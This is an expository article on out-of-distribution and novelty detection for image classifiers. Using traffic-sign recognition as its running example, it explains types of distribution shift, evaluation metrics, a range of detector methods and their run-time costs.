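# Detecting inputs outside a machine learning model's training context: out-of-distribution detection, novelty detection and SafeML

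## What it means for an input to lie outside a model's training context

A machine learning model learns its task from examples. Its developers collect data, train the model on one part, and publish its error rate on another part that they kept back for testing. The conditions under which they collected the data are the model's training context. Once in use, the model may receive inputs from quite different conditions, and it will usually produce an answer anyway. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods try to identify such inputs during operation. An OOD input comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. Most OOD detection methods score each input separately. Others, including SafeML, compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data.

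Traffic sign recognition in Germany shows how much can depend on the data. A camera in a car photographs a sign, and a classifier assigns the picture to a class such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". The best-known dataset for the task, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), holds more than 50,000 pictures in 43 classes. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, trained a modern image classifier on GTSRB and measured an accuracy of 99.9% on the benchmark's own held-back pictures. On computer-generated pictures of the same 43 signs, the same classifier scored 87% to 89%, and on an older synthetic dataset called CATERED only 77%. Part of the CATERED result comes from the dataset itself, since even a classifier trained on CATERED reached just 86% there. That excuse fails for the newer pictures, on which a classifier trained on similar ones got 99.5%,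 so the loss of ten points or more comes from the change of data. (Rendered pictures are not German roads, so none of these figures predicts how a real car would do.)

### What a test result covers

The model takes a picture x, whose correct class is y, and outputs a class f(x). The conditions that produced the data have a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each picture occurring with each correct class. The model's true error rate is the probability, under p, that f(x) differs from y. The fraction of test pictures the model gets wrong is an estimate of this rate. If the model misclassifies 50 of 10,000 pictures drawn at random from p, the estimate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36% to 0.64%.

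That interval accounts for chance in which pictures were drawn, but not for a change in p. Under a different distribution, the same model has another error rate, which the old test set does not bound.

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) treats a model's application scope, the set of situations its makers intend it for, as a population in the sense used in survey statistics, with limits in time, space and subject matter. Its example is all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. A test result carries a statistical guarantee if the test data represent that population and the model is used only within it. The guarantee no longer holds if the car is driven in the United States, which is outside the population. It also fails if all the test pictures were taken between May and October, because the data will then include no signs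 with snow on them.

### How the data can change

The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y). The term p(x) describes which pictures occur, p(y) how common each class is, p(y|x) which class is correct for a given picture, and p(x|y) what the members of a class look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines the standard types of shift by which of these factors changes.

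In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on daytime pictures may be used at night, when a stop sign looks darker but is still a stop sign. A blurring camera or unexpectedly heavy rain has the same effect. Researchers disagree on whether a monitor should raise an alarm in these cases. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts such pictures as in-distribution, on the grounds that a good model should handle them. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for medical images, requires detectors to flag them, because hospitals often have too little training data to make a model robust to changes such as a new scanner. Both positions seem reasonable for their own setting, and the choice determines what counts as a false alarm.

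In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 99.5% of ordinary signs and 90% of roadworks signs. If roadworks signs make up 5% of the test data, its overall accuracy is about 99.0%. If the car then drives on a motorway under repair, where 30% of the signs are roadworks signs, accuracy falls to about 96.7%, even though the signs of each kind look the same as those in the test data.

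A new class is a more drastic change in p(y), since it gives probability to a class that had none before. Hodge and colleagues use this case to illustrate label shift, but the two are worth separating because their consequences differ. A model can still classify every picture correctly when only the class proportions change, but it has no correct answer available for a picture of a new class. The dataset of Sielemann and colleagues covers 211 German sign classes, some of which the authorities published only in 2020. A classifier with the 43 GTSRB classes has to assign every other sign to one of those 43.

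Concept drift is a change over time in p(y|x), the correct output for a given input. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or deprecated more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. The introduced signs are new classes in the sense above. A withdrawn sign that remains on its post is an example of concept drift, because the correct output for the same image has changed. In pure concept drift, p(x) doesn't change, so a monitor that uses only inputs can't detect the drift, whether it examines them singly or in batches. Detecting it requires new correct labels.

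Real changes rarely affect only one distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a change in p(y) normally changes p(x) as well. Input monitors therefore have a chance of noticing label shifts. Terminology also varies between papers. Yang and colleagues use "semantic shift" mainly for new classes. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call new classes "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known objects in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck.

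### Training distribution, competence and scope

When people say that an input is "outside" what a model can handle, they may mean any of three boundaries. The first is the edge of the training distribution, which depends on what data the developers happened to collect. The second surrounds the inputs on which the model performs well. The third is the application scope, which, unlike the other two, people decide on and write down. For vehicles, engineers call this scope the operational design domain.

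Hodge and colleagues draw the boundaries as nested regions. W is everything a system could encounter in the world. W contains C, the operational design domain, and C contains M, the part of the domain that the model covers. M has gaps left by training, which they label B. In their traffic-sign examples, a Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market is outside C. A rare European sign with only a handful of training pictures can be inside C but outside M. A sign that the model failed to learn because of how its developers tuned the training is in B.

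Rare signs are a practical problem, though perhaps a milder one than the drawing suggests. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million sign pictures in 454 classes from around the world. ResNet50, a standard network, correctly classified 92.6% of all test pictures, but only 83.8% of those from classes with fewer than 40 test pictures, which also had few training pictures. CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, scored 95.3% overall and 92.9% on these rare classes.

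The same study shows that models can perform well on data from outside their training set. Zhao and colleagues removed GTSRB and every other German picture from the training pool, fine-tuned 19 models on the rest and tested them on GTSRB. The models classified between 90% and 95% of the German signs correctly. These signs were new to this training but not very unfamiliar, since the pool still held Belgian and Polish signs. A detector that flagged every German sign would have identified the data's origin correctly, but at least 90% of its flags would have been on signs that the model classified correctly.

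The nested drawing cannot show this result, because its M never extends past C. It also counts the gaps B as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, even though a picture in B may look just like the training pictures, and so it conflates the training distribution with the model's competence. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) separates the two. It defines the model's own region as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the correct answer, and lets this region overlap with the in-distribution region without either containing the other. This allows two kinds of mismatch, since a perfect OOD detector rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies correctly and accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. New classes can produce only the second mismatch, because the model is never right about a class it does not have.

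The training distribution is also the hardest of these boundaries to locate. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step in that series clearly marks where the pictures stop being in-distribution. Citing earlier work on high-dimensional data, they add that even ordinary test pictures almost never lie geometrically between the training pictures, so only the training pictures themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. They do find it clear to define a set of pictures as out-of-distribution for a model if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen value. This definition applies to sets rather than single pictures, and the same set can be out-of-distribution for one model but not another.

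Zhang and colleagues instead define the term by how well two distributions can be separated. One distribution is OOD relative to another if, for any probability below 1, some region holds at least that much of the first distribution and practically none of the second. By this test, a car is OOD for a dataset of animals, but the motorway with too many roadworks signs is not, nor is a night drive if the training data contain some dusk. The definition is clear, but it excludes many cases a carmaker would want to know about.

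### Model fit, input quality and scope

These boundaries matter because a model's output may be wrong. Kläs divides the chance of error into layers by source, following a scheme he had proposed with Vollmer.

Model-fit uncertainty is the chance of error that remains on good inputs inside the model's application scope, because any trained model is only an approximation. Developers estimate it by testing the model on clean data. Input-quality uncertainty is the added chance of error from poor inputs inside the scope, such as a blurred picture, a picture taken through a dirty lens, or a sign so distant that it fills only a few pixels. For example, Zhao and colleagues report that ResNet50's accuracy fell from 92.6% on all test pictures to 87.7% on those smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. Scope uncertainty is the added chance of error because the model may be in use outside its application scope. Detectors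 of unfamiliar inputs, including SafeML, address only scope uncertainty.

An example shows how the layers combine. Suppose a picture has a 2% chance of error inside the scope, counting both fit and quality, and there is a 10% chance that the car has left the scope. If every output outside the scope were wrong, the total chance of error would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. This is a worst case, and the results from the models trained without German pictures suggest it can be far too high.

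Whether a problem with an input is one of quality or scope depends on how the developers defined the scope. Fog, for example, is a quality problem if the system is meant for all weather, but a scope problem if it is meant only for clear days. Some scope limits are easy to check without statistics. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the example of comparing a car's GPS position with the borders of the intended region. Statistical detectors are for limits that nobody anticipated or that no sensor measures directly.

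### One input or a batch

A single-input detector computes a score S(x) for each input, with higher scores for more unusual inputs, and flags the input if its score reaches a threshold λ. A batch comparison collects a buffer of recent inputs and then computes a statistical distance, which measures how far the buffer's distribution is from that of the training data.

Single-input and batch monitors detect different kinds of change. On the motorway under repair, every sign is a normal German sign, so a single-input detector has nothing to flag, but the proportions of signs in a batch may reveal the change. One Chinese sign among 500 German ones barely changes the batch's distribution, but a good single-input score might detect it immediately. A batch also takes time to fill, and an alarm about it does not identify which sign may be misclassified.

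Several older research fields overlap with OOD detection, and Yang and colleagues sort them by task. Anomaly detection flags any departure from a defined normal state, whether in content or only in appearance. Novelty detection learns what is normal from normal examples alone and flags anything that doesn't fit, usually a new class. Open-set recognition must also classify the known classes correctly, so it is nearly the same task as OOD detection, though the two are usually benchmarked differently. Outlier detection has no training phase and searches one complete dataset for items that differ from the rest. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), describes the same scheme.

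### Measuring a monitor

At a fixed threshold, a monitor's detection rate is the share of out-of-scope inputs (or batches) that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of in-scope inputs (or batches) that it flags. Benchmarks rarely have a written scope, so one dataset's test images usually count as in-scope and images from other datasets as out-of-scope.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, papers often also report the false alarm rate at 95%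 detection, which is the share of normal inputs the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs.

This number is usually called FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but papers differ on which class is "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, which gives the meaning just described. The first version of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) treat normal inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones.

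The same detector can get quite different results under the two conventions. Suppose it is tested on 1,000 normal and 1,000 OOD pictures. At one threshold, it catches 950 OOD pictures and flags 300 normal ones. At a stricter threshold, it catches 600 OOD pictures and flags only 50 normal ones. FPR@95 is 30% if OOD is the positive class, but 40% if normal is, because the stricter threshold accepts 400 OOD pictures as normal. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as long as the score is reversed along with the labels.

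Some papers are inconsistent about whether OOD or normal inputs count as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines FPR@95 as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for normal but then connects it with false alarms, although an OOD input accepted as normal is a missed detection. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive but measure the false positive rate when 95% of normal inputs are classified correctly. Taken literally, that rate would always be 5%, so they presumably report missed detections.

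None of these measures accounts for how rare out-of-scope inputs are in use. If one sign in 1,000 is out of scope, a monitor with 95% detection and a 5% false alarm rate will, over 100,000 signs, catch 95 of the 100 out-of-scope signs and wrongly flag 4,995 others. About 98% of its alarms would be false.

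## How detectors judge a single input

Most single-input detectors follow the same recipe. Developers choose a formula for the score S(x), compute it for in-scope inputs that they held back from training, and set the threshold λ so that only a small share of those inputs reaches it. Detectors differ mainly in the formula. (Many papers publish a confidence instead, which is high for familiar inputs, and flag low values. Reversing the sign gives the same detector.)

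### Setting the threshold

Suppose the developers of a sign classifier hold back 10,000 pictures of German signs and compute a score for each. They set λ to the 9,501st smallest score, so the detector accepts 9,500 of the pictures and flags 500. The false alarm rate on further pictures from the same distribution will then be about 5%, give or take 0.4 percentage points because the 10,000 pictures are only a sample. With 200 held-back pictures, the margin would be about 3 points. The network must not have trained on the held-back pictures, because networks usually fit their training pictures more closely than new ones. A threshold set on training pictures would therefore tend to be too low and cause more than 5% false alarms.

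The 5% false-alarm rate also holds only if the held-back pictures represent what the system will encounter in use. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) lists this as an explicit assumption of its detector. Research papers use 5% by convention, but it may be far too high for a product. At that rate, a car that passes 200 signs an hour would raise ten false alarms an hour. Setting the detector to accept 99.9% of in-scope data would reduce this to one every five hours, but it would also miss more unfamiliar signs.

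Setting the threshold on held-back pictures fixes the false alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown, because the procedure uses no out-of-scope inputs. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, count this independence from OOD data as an advantage, and it does help developers who don't know what their system will meet. But their measurements show how much the detection rate can vary at a fixed threshold. Using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, they set one detector's threshold to keep 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The detector caught 90.8% of photographs of house numbers but only 16.5% of photographs of places.

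### Boundaries, densities and reconstructions

Novelty detectors in the strict sense learn what normal inputs look like without using the classifier. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) sorts most of them into one-class, density and reconstruction models.

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) is the classic one-class model. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region of the input space such that a new normal input falls outside it with a probability chosen in advance. Their method learns a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside:

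f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ, with S(x) = −f(x).

Here the xᵢ are training examples and k measures similarity. A common choice is k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. An optimization procedure chooses the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. Most weights are usually zero, and the examples with nonzero weights, called support vectors, define the boundary. An input counts as normal if its total weighted similarity to the support vectors is high enough.

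The parameter ν controls how tightly the boundary fits. According to the documentation for *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, scikit-learn's widely used implementation, ν is an upper limit on the fraction of training errors and a lower limit on the fraction of support vectors. With ν = 0.05, at most 5% of the training examples lie outside the boundary. The method therefore has a built-in threshold, though developers would still want to check it on held-out data.

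The main assumption is that k captures the kind of similarity that matters. It mostly doesn't for raw pixels, because moving a sign a few pixels to the left can change the distance more than replacing the number on it. Developers can avoid this by applying the SVM to features from a neural network. Deep SVDD, a deep one-class model, instead trains a network φ to map normal examples close to a fixed point c and uses the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖² as the score.

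Density models estimate the probability density p̂(x) of normal inputs and use S(x) = −log p̂(x) as the score. The model can be a mixture of a few Gaussian distributions or, for images, a deep generative model such as a variational autoencoder. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs have low density and that the model estimates density well. Both assumptions can fail. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that found densities from deep generative models unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

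Features unrelated to an image's content, such as a plain background, can dominate its density. The likelihood ratio method tries to remove their influence with a second density model, p_b, trained on deliberately corrupted inputs so that it learns mainly the background. The score is S(x) = log p_b(x) − log p̂(x), so the background's contributions largely cancel. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, compares this score with one based on p̂ alone and shows normal and OOD data overlapping less under the ratio.

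Reconstruction methods train an autoencoder, in which an encoder h compresses an input to a short code and a decoder g reconstructs the input from that code. The score is the reconstruction error, S(x) = ‖x − g(h(x))‖². A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 numbers, so an autoencoder with a 64-number code can't store each pixel separately and has to rely on regularities in German signs. This is meant to make it reconstruct German signs well and other pictures badly. But an autoencoder with a long code may learn to copy almost anything, and a very plain picture may be easy to reconstruct even if the training data contained nothing like it.

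Ferreira and colleagues also point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the inputs an autoencoder treats as familiar may not be the ones the classifier can handle. But because the monitor is independent of the classifier, a separate safety team can build it without changing the classifier. Ferreira and colleagues recommend input monitoring where the operational design domain is clearly defined and the classifier makes almost no errors inside it.

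### Scores from the classifier's output

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces one number per class, the logits z₁, ..., z_K. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, and developers usually read them as class probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest output score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and researchers still compare newer detectors with it.

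The probabilities are misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the highest class probability averaged 91%. They attribute such confidence to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. However, a detector needs only the order of the scores, and a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

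Softmax also discards information. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed to use the logits directly, through the energy

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T).

T is a temperature, which they set to 1, and the score is S(x) = E(x). Without the minus sign, and with T = 1, the quantity is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is close to the largest logit whenever one logit is well above the rest. Familiar inputs tend to have a high log-sum-exp and therefore a low energy. (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives the same formula but describes OOD inputs as having the lower energy, which is the wrong way round.)

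Three sets of logits show the difference between the two scores:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10.0 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | 3.0 |
| (5, 5, −6) | 0.5000 | 5.7 |

In the first two rows, the top logit leads the others by 8 and 9, so both inputs get the same three probabilities, with a maximum of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.9995. No score computed from the probabilities could separate them. Their log-sum-exp values are 10.0 and 3.0, so an energy detector that flags values below 4 would flag only the second input. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

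The third row could be a blurred sign that is either a speed limit of 30 or one of 80. A softmax detector would flag it before the inputs in the other two rows, because the maximum softmax probability is high when one class clearly beats the others, and here neither does. The energy detector would accept it, because energy is low when there is strong evidence for any known class, and here there is strong evidence for two. Energy therefore seems better suited to detecting inputs outside the scope, though softmax may well be better for detecting likely errors inside it.

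Training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Once the network classifies a picture correctly, a small step of this kind on its logits increases their log-sum-exp, which lowers the picture's energy. Liu and colleagues argue that training therefore lowers the energy of the training data overall, so familiar inputs should tend to have low energy. This is not guaranteed, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to all of a picture's logits changes its energy without changing the loss.

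ODIN, an earlier method, keeps the softmax probability but tries to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It divides the logits by a high temperature and slightly changes the input to increase the top probability, which tends to rise more for familiar inputs. It tunes the temperature and the size of the change on OOD examples. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) objects that developers often have no such examples.

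### Distances between features

The layer before the classifier's logits represents each input as a feature vector φ(x), which has 2,048 numbers in ResNet50. Distance-based detectors measure how far this vector is from those of the training data.

The method of Lee and colleagues first computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and then one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

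S(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales distance by how much the features normally vary in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the class mean by 2 units in only the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1, which is ordinary, while the same difference in only the second feature scores (2/0.5)² = 16.

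The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such distributions lead to exactly the softmax form of the class probabilities. But other distributions do too, so a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. Sun and colleagues tested the features of their CIFAR-10 network and rejected normality for every class at the 5% level. The score can still rank inputs well when the Gaussian assumption is false, but there is then no reason to expect a good ranking on every dataset.

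Lee and colleagues also changed the input slightly, as in ODIN, and combined distances from several layers, using weights fitted on validation samples. In a test of a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, with the threshold set to keep 95% of normal pictures, the plain formula detected 54.5% of the photographs and the version with both changes detected 96.4%. Results reported for "the Mahalanobis detector" can therefore differ widely depending on which version was tested.

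Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by using the k nearest neighbours. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training picture, scale it to length 1, and store it.
2. Do the same for the new input, giving z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖.
3. Compute the distance from z to every stored vector and sort the distances.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance, r_k(z), as the score.

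A large r_k means that few training pictures are nearby, so the score acts as a rough density estimate in feature space. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The scaling in the first step was essential because normal inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs. Without scaling, that length alone can put normal inputs far from each other. On ImageNet, scaling reduced the share of missed OOD inputs by 61 percentage points.

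The nearest-neighbour method assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, but like the Mahalanobis distance it depends on the network placing unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. A classifier trained only to tell 43 signs apart may discard details that don't help with that task. If it maps a Chinese sign to the same features as a German one, both detectors will give the two signs the same score. Changing the training can help, and Sun and colleagues got better results when they trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes other pictures away.

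Some methods describe the training features in more detail than a single cloud per class, but without storing every training vector. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) builds on an approach that divides the training features of each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The monitor flags an input whose features lie outside all the boxes of its predicted class. Other monitors described by Ferreira and colleagues record only which neurons are active, and flag patterns that never occurred in training. All these methods require choosing a layer, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on how to choose it.

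### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several networks on the same task with different random starting weights and compare their outputs. Training makes the networks agree on familiar inputs but doesn't require them to agree elsewhere, so disagreement may indicate an unfamiliar input.

If M networks give probability vectors p₁, ..., p_M with average p̄, a common measure of disagreement is

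S(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Take two networks and two classes. If one network outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is (0.5, 0.5) with entropy 0.69. Each network alone has an entropy of only 0.06, so the score is about 0.64. If both networks output (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the score is 0, because they agree that the picture is ambiguous. The average probability alone could not distinguish these cases.

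Training several networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular substitute, uses one network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the neurons. Developers normally disable dropout after training. If they leave it on, repeated runs on the same input give different outputs, which the detector can compare in the same way. Both methods fail on inputs that all the networks or runs misjudge alike, which is quite possible when they share an architecture and a training set. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that approximations of model uncertainty are still either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems, depending on how much they simplify.

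*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) describes a way to get a similar signal without repeated runs. Before deployment, the method uses gradients on the training data to find the directions in which small changes to the network's weights would noticeably alter its outputs on that data. The training data barely constrain the weights in the remaining directions. For a new input, the detector estimates how much changes in these remaining directions would alter the output. A large estimate means that networks that fit the training data about equally well could give quite different outputs for this input.

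### Training with sample outliers

All of the scores above can work without examples of unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, developers collect a large and varied set of out-of-scope pictures and use them to train the classifier. For each of these outliers, they add a penalty of −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x) to the usual loss on in-scope pictures. The penalty is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability. The detector can then use the maximum softmax probability as before.

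Liu and colleagues use energy in the penalty instead. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also emphasizes this difference. They choose two limits, m_in and a higher one, m_out. An in-scope picture adds max(0, E(x) − m_in)² to the loss, and an outlier adds max(0, m_out − E(x))². A picture on the correct side of its limit adds nothing, so the penalty pushes the two groups apart only until they reach their limits.

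The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, with pictures that also appear in CIFAR removed. Ten passes of additional training reduced the CIFAR-10 detector's average miss rate on OOD pictures from 33.0% to 3.3% across six test datasets.

The improvement is large, but it depends on how well the sample represents the inputs the system will later receive. The web pictures were very varied, and so were the test datasets. A carmaker that collected foreign signs and advertising posters would have good reason to expect the detector to catch more of these, but much less reason to expect this for a kind of object that nobody thought of collecting. Developers also have to retrain the classifier and test its accuracy again.

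### What vision-language models change

CLIP and similar vision-language models convert both pictures and texts into vectors in a common space, where a picture lies close to texts that describe it. This makes it possible to describe the known classes in words. For maximum concept matching, developers write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and compute the cosine similarity sₖ between the picture's vector and that of each prompt. They then apply softmax to the similarities and treat the result like a classifier's output:

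S(x) = 1 − maxₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is a temperature. As *T-QPM* (2026) notes, this needs no training on the task.

Newer versions also include prompts for what lies outside the classes. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that add prompts such as "an unrelated object". These prompts enter only the sum in the denominator, so a picture that matches one of them gets a higher score. Suppose a poster has similarities of 0.22 and 0.21 to two sign classes and 0.28 to the prompt "an advertising poster". With τ = 0.01, the score is 0.27 without the outside prompt and 0.998 with it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIPN, which uses prompts that contain a negation, and negative-label methods, which add the names of many concepts outside the classes.

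CLIP was trained on such a wide range of pictures that it makes little sense to ask whether an input differs from its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* therefore defines the task as detecting pictures that belong to none of the classes named by the user. This list of classes is closer to an application scope than to a training distribution, because people write it down. But the list covers only classes, so the detector should accept a night picture of a stop sign even if the classifier it protects was never trained on one. A separate vision-language model also shares a drawback with an autoencoder, because it can represent an input differently from the classifier.

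Lee, Cao and colleagues found that the detectors withstood common image noise well but were highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompts, which makes wording a new source of error. Developers still need in-scope pictures to set λ, and must reset it whenever they change a prompt. *T-QPM* adds that existing detectors of this kind assume an environment that does not change over time.

### Combining scores and adapting during use

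In other recent work, Gursoy and Mansard combine three signals from one unmodified classifier, because a detector that uses a single signal fails whenever an unfamiliar input leaves that signal normal. The first signal is the energy, computed after subtracting each class's average logit, since some classes have high logits on every input. The second is how fragile the decision is, measured by the ratio Δ²/‖g‖², where Δ is the margin between the top logit and the average of the next four, and g is the gradient of Δ with respect to the features. This ratio approximates the squared distance the features would have to move for the margin to reach zero, and a small value is treated as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The third is how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped.

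Gursoy and Mansard's detector standardizes all three signals on held-out in-scope data and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the current input. It had the best average AUROC of the 16 methods they compared on images altered to fool the classifier, though the alterations did not target the detectors. The third signal would need a different design for traffic signs, because mirroring turns "keep right" into "keep left". Gursoy and Mansard warn against mirroring for classes that involve orientation, digits or text.

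*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) introduces DART, a detector that learns during operation. DART maintains one typical feature vector for in-distribution inputs and one for OOD inputs, and updates both as new batches arrive. It still scores each input separately, by its position along the axis between the two vectors. The updates let the detector adjust when, for example, fog changes how every input looks. They also make the scores depend on earlier inputs, so a false alarm rate measured before deployment may not stay valid. *SABRE* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to choose among existing detectors within a fixed budget, without changing how those detectors score inputs.

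### Access to the model and cost at run time

A company that buys a classifier may receive only its outputs, which limits which scores it can compute. If the supplier provides probabilities but not logits, the company can compute the maximum softmax probability but not the energy score, because softmax removes the information that energy uses.

| Score | Access to the monitored classifier | Extra work per input | Extra storage |
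|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM, density model or autoencoder on raw inputs | None | One run of a separate model | The separate model |
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | Almost none | None |
| Energy | Logits | Almost none | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, for new inputs and training data | One distance per class | Class means and one matrix |
| k nearest neighbours | Features, for new inputs and training data | Search through stored vectors | One vector per stored picture |
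| Ensemble | Training of several classifiers | One run per additional classifier | The additional classifiers |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Control over dropout | Several repeated runs | None |
| Curvature of the weights | Weights, gradients and training data | Gradient computation | A compressed matrix |
| Training with outliers | Retraining | None beyond the chosen score | None |
| Vision-language model | None | One run of its image encoder | The model and the prompt vectors |

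*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* gives figures for several of these on ImageNet with a ResNet50 classifier. The maximum softmax probability adds less than 0.0001% to the computation of a normal run. ODIN adds 300%, because it computes a gradient for the input and then runs the network again. Nearest neighbours add 64% and need 10.5 gigabytes, since they store 2,048 numbers for each of the 1.28 million training pictures. A sign classifier with 50,000 training pictures and equally long feature vectors would need only about 0.4 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues reduced storage by keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, and with k reduced to 10 they got about the same detection performance.

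Reports of how much computation the Mahalanobis distance needs vary widely. Sun and colleagues measured 35.8 milliseconds per picture on ImageNet, compared with 7.0 for energy and 10.3 for nearest neighbours with all the vectors. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports 113% more computation for a recent variant. But *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) calls the overhead negligible, and *MM++* (2026), which combines distances from two layers, reports 0.002 milliseconds per picture on a graphics processor.

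Much of this gap could come from the implementation. A simple program multiplies by the 2,048 by 2,048 matrix once for each of the 1,000 classes. Because all classes share the matrix, a program can instead transform the features once and then compute ordinary distances to the transformed class means. By a rough count, that takes 0.15% of the computation of a normal run.

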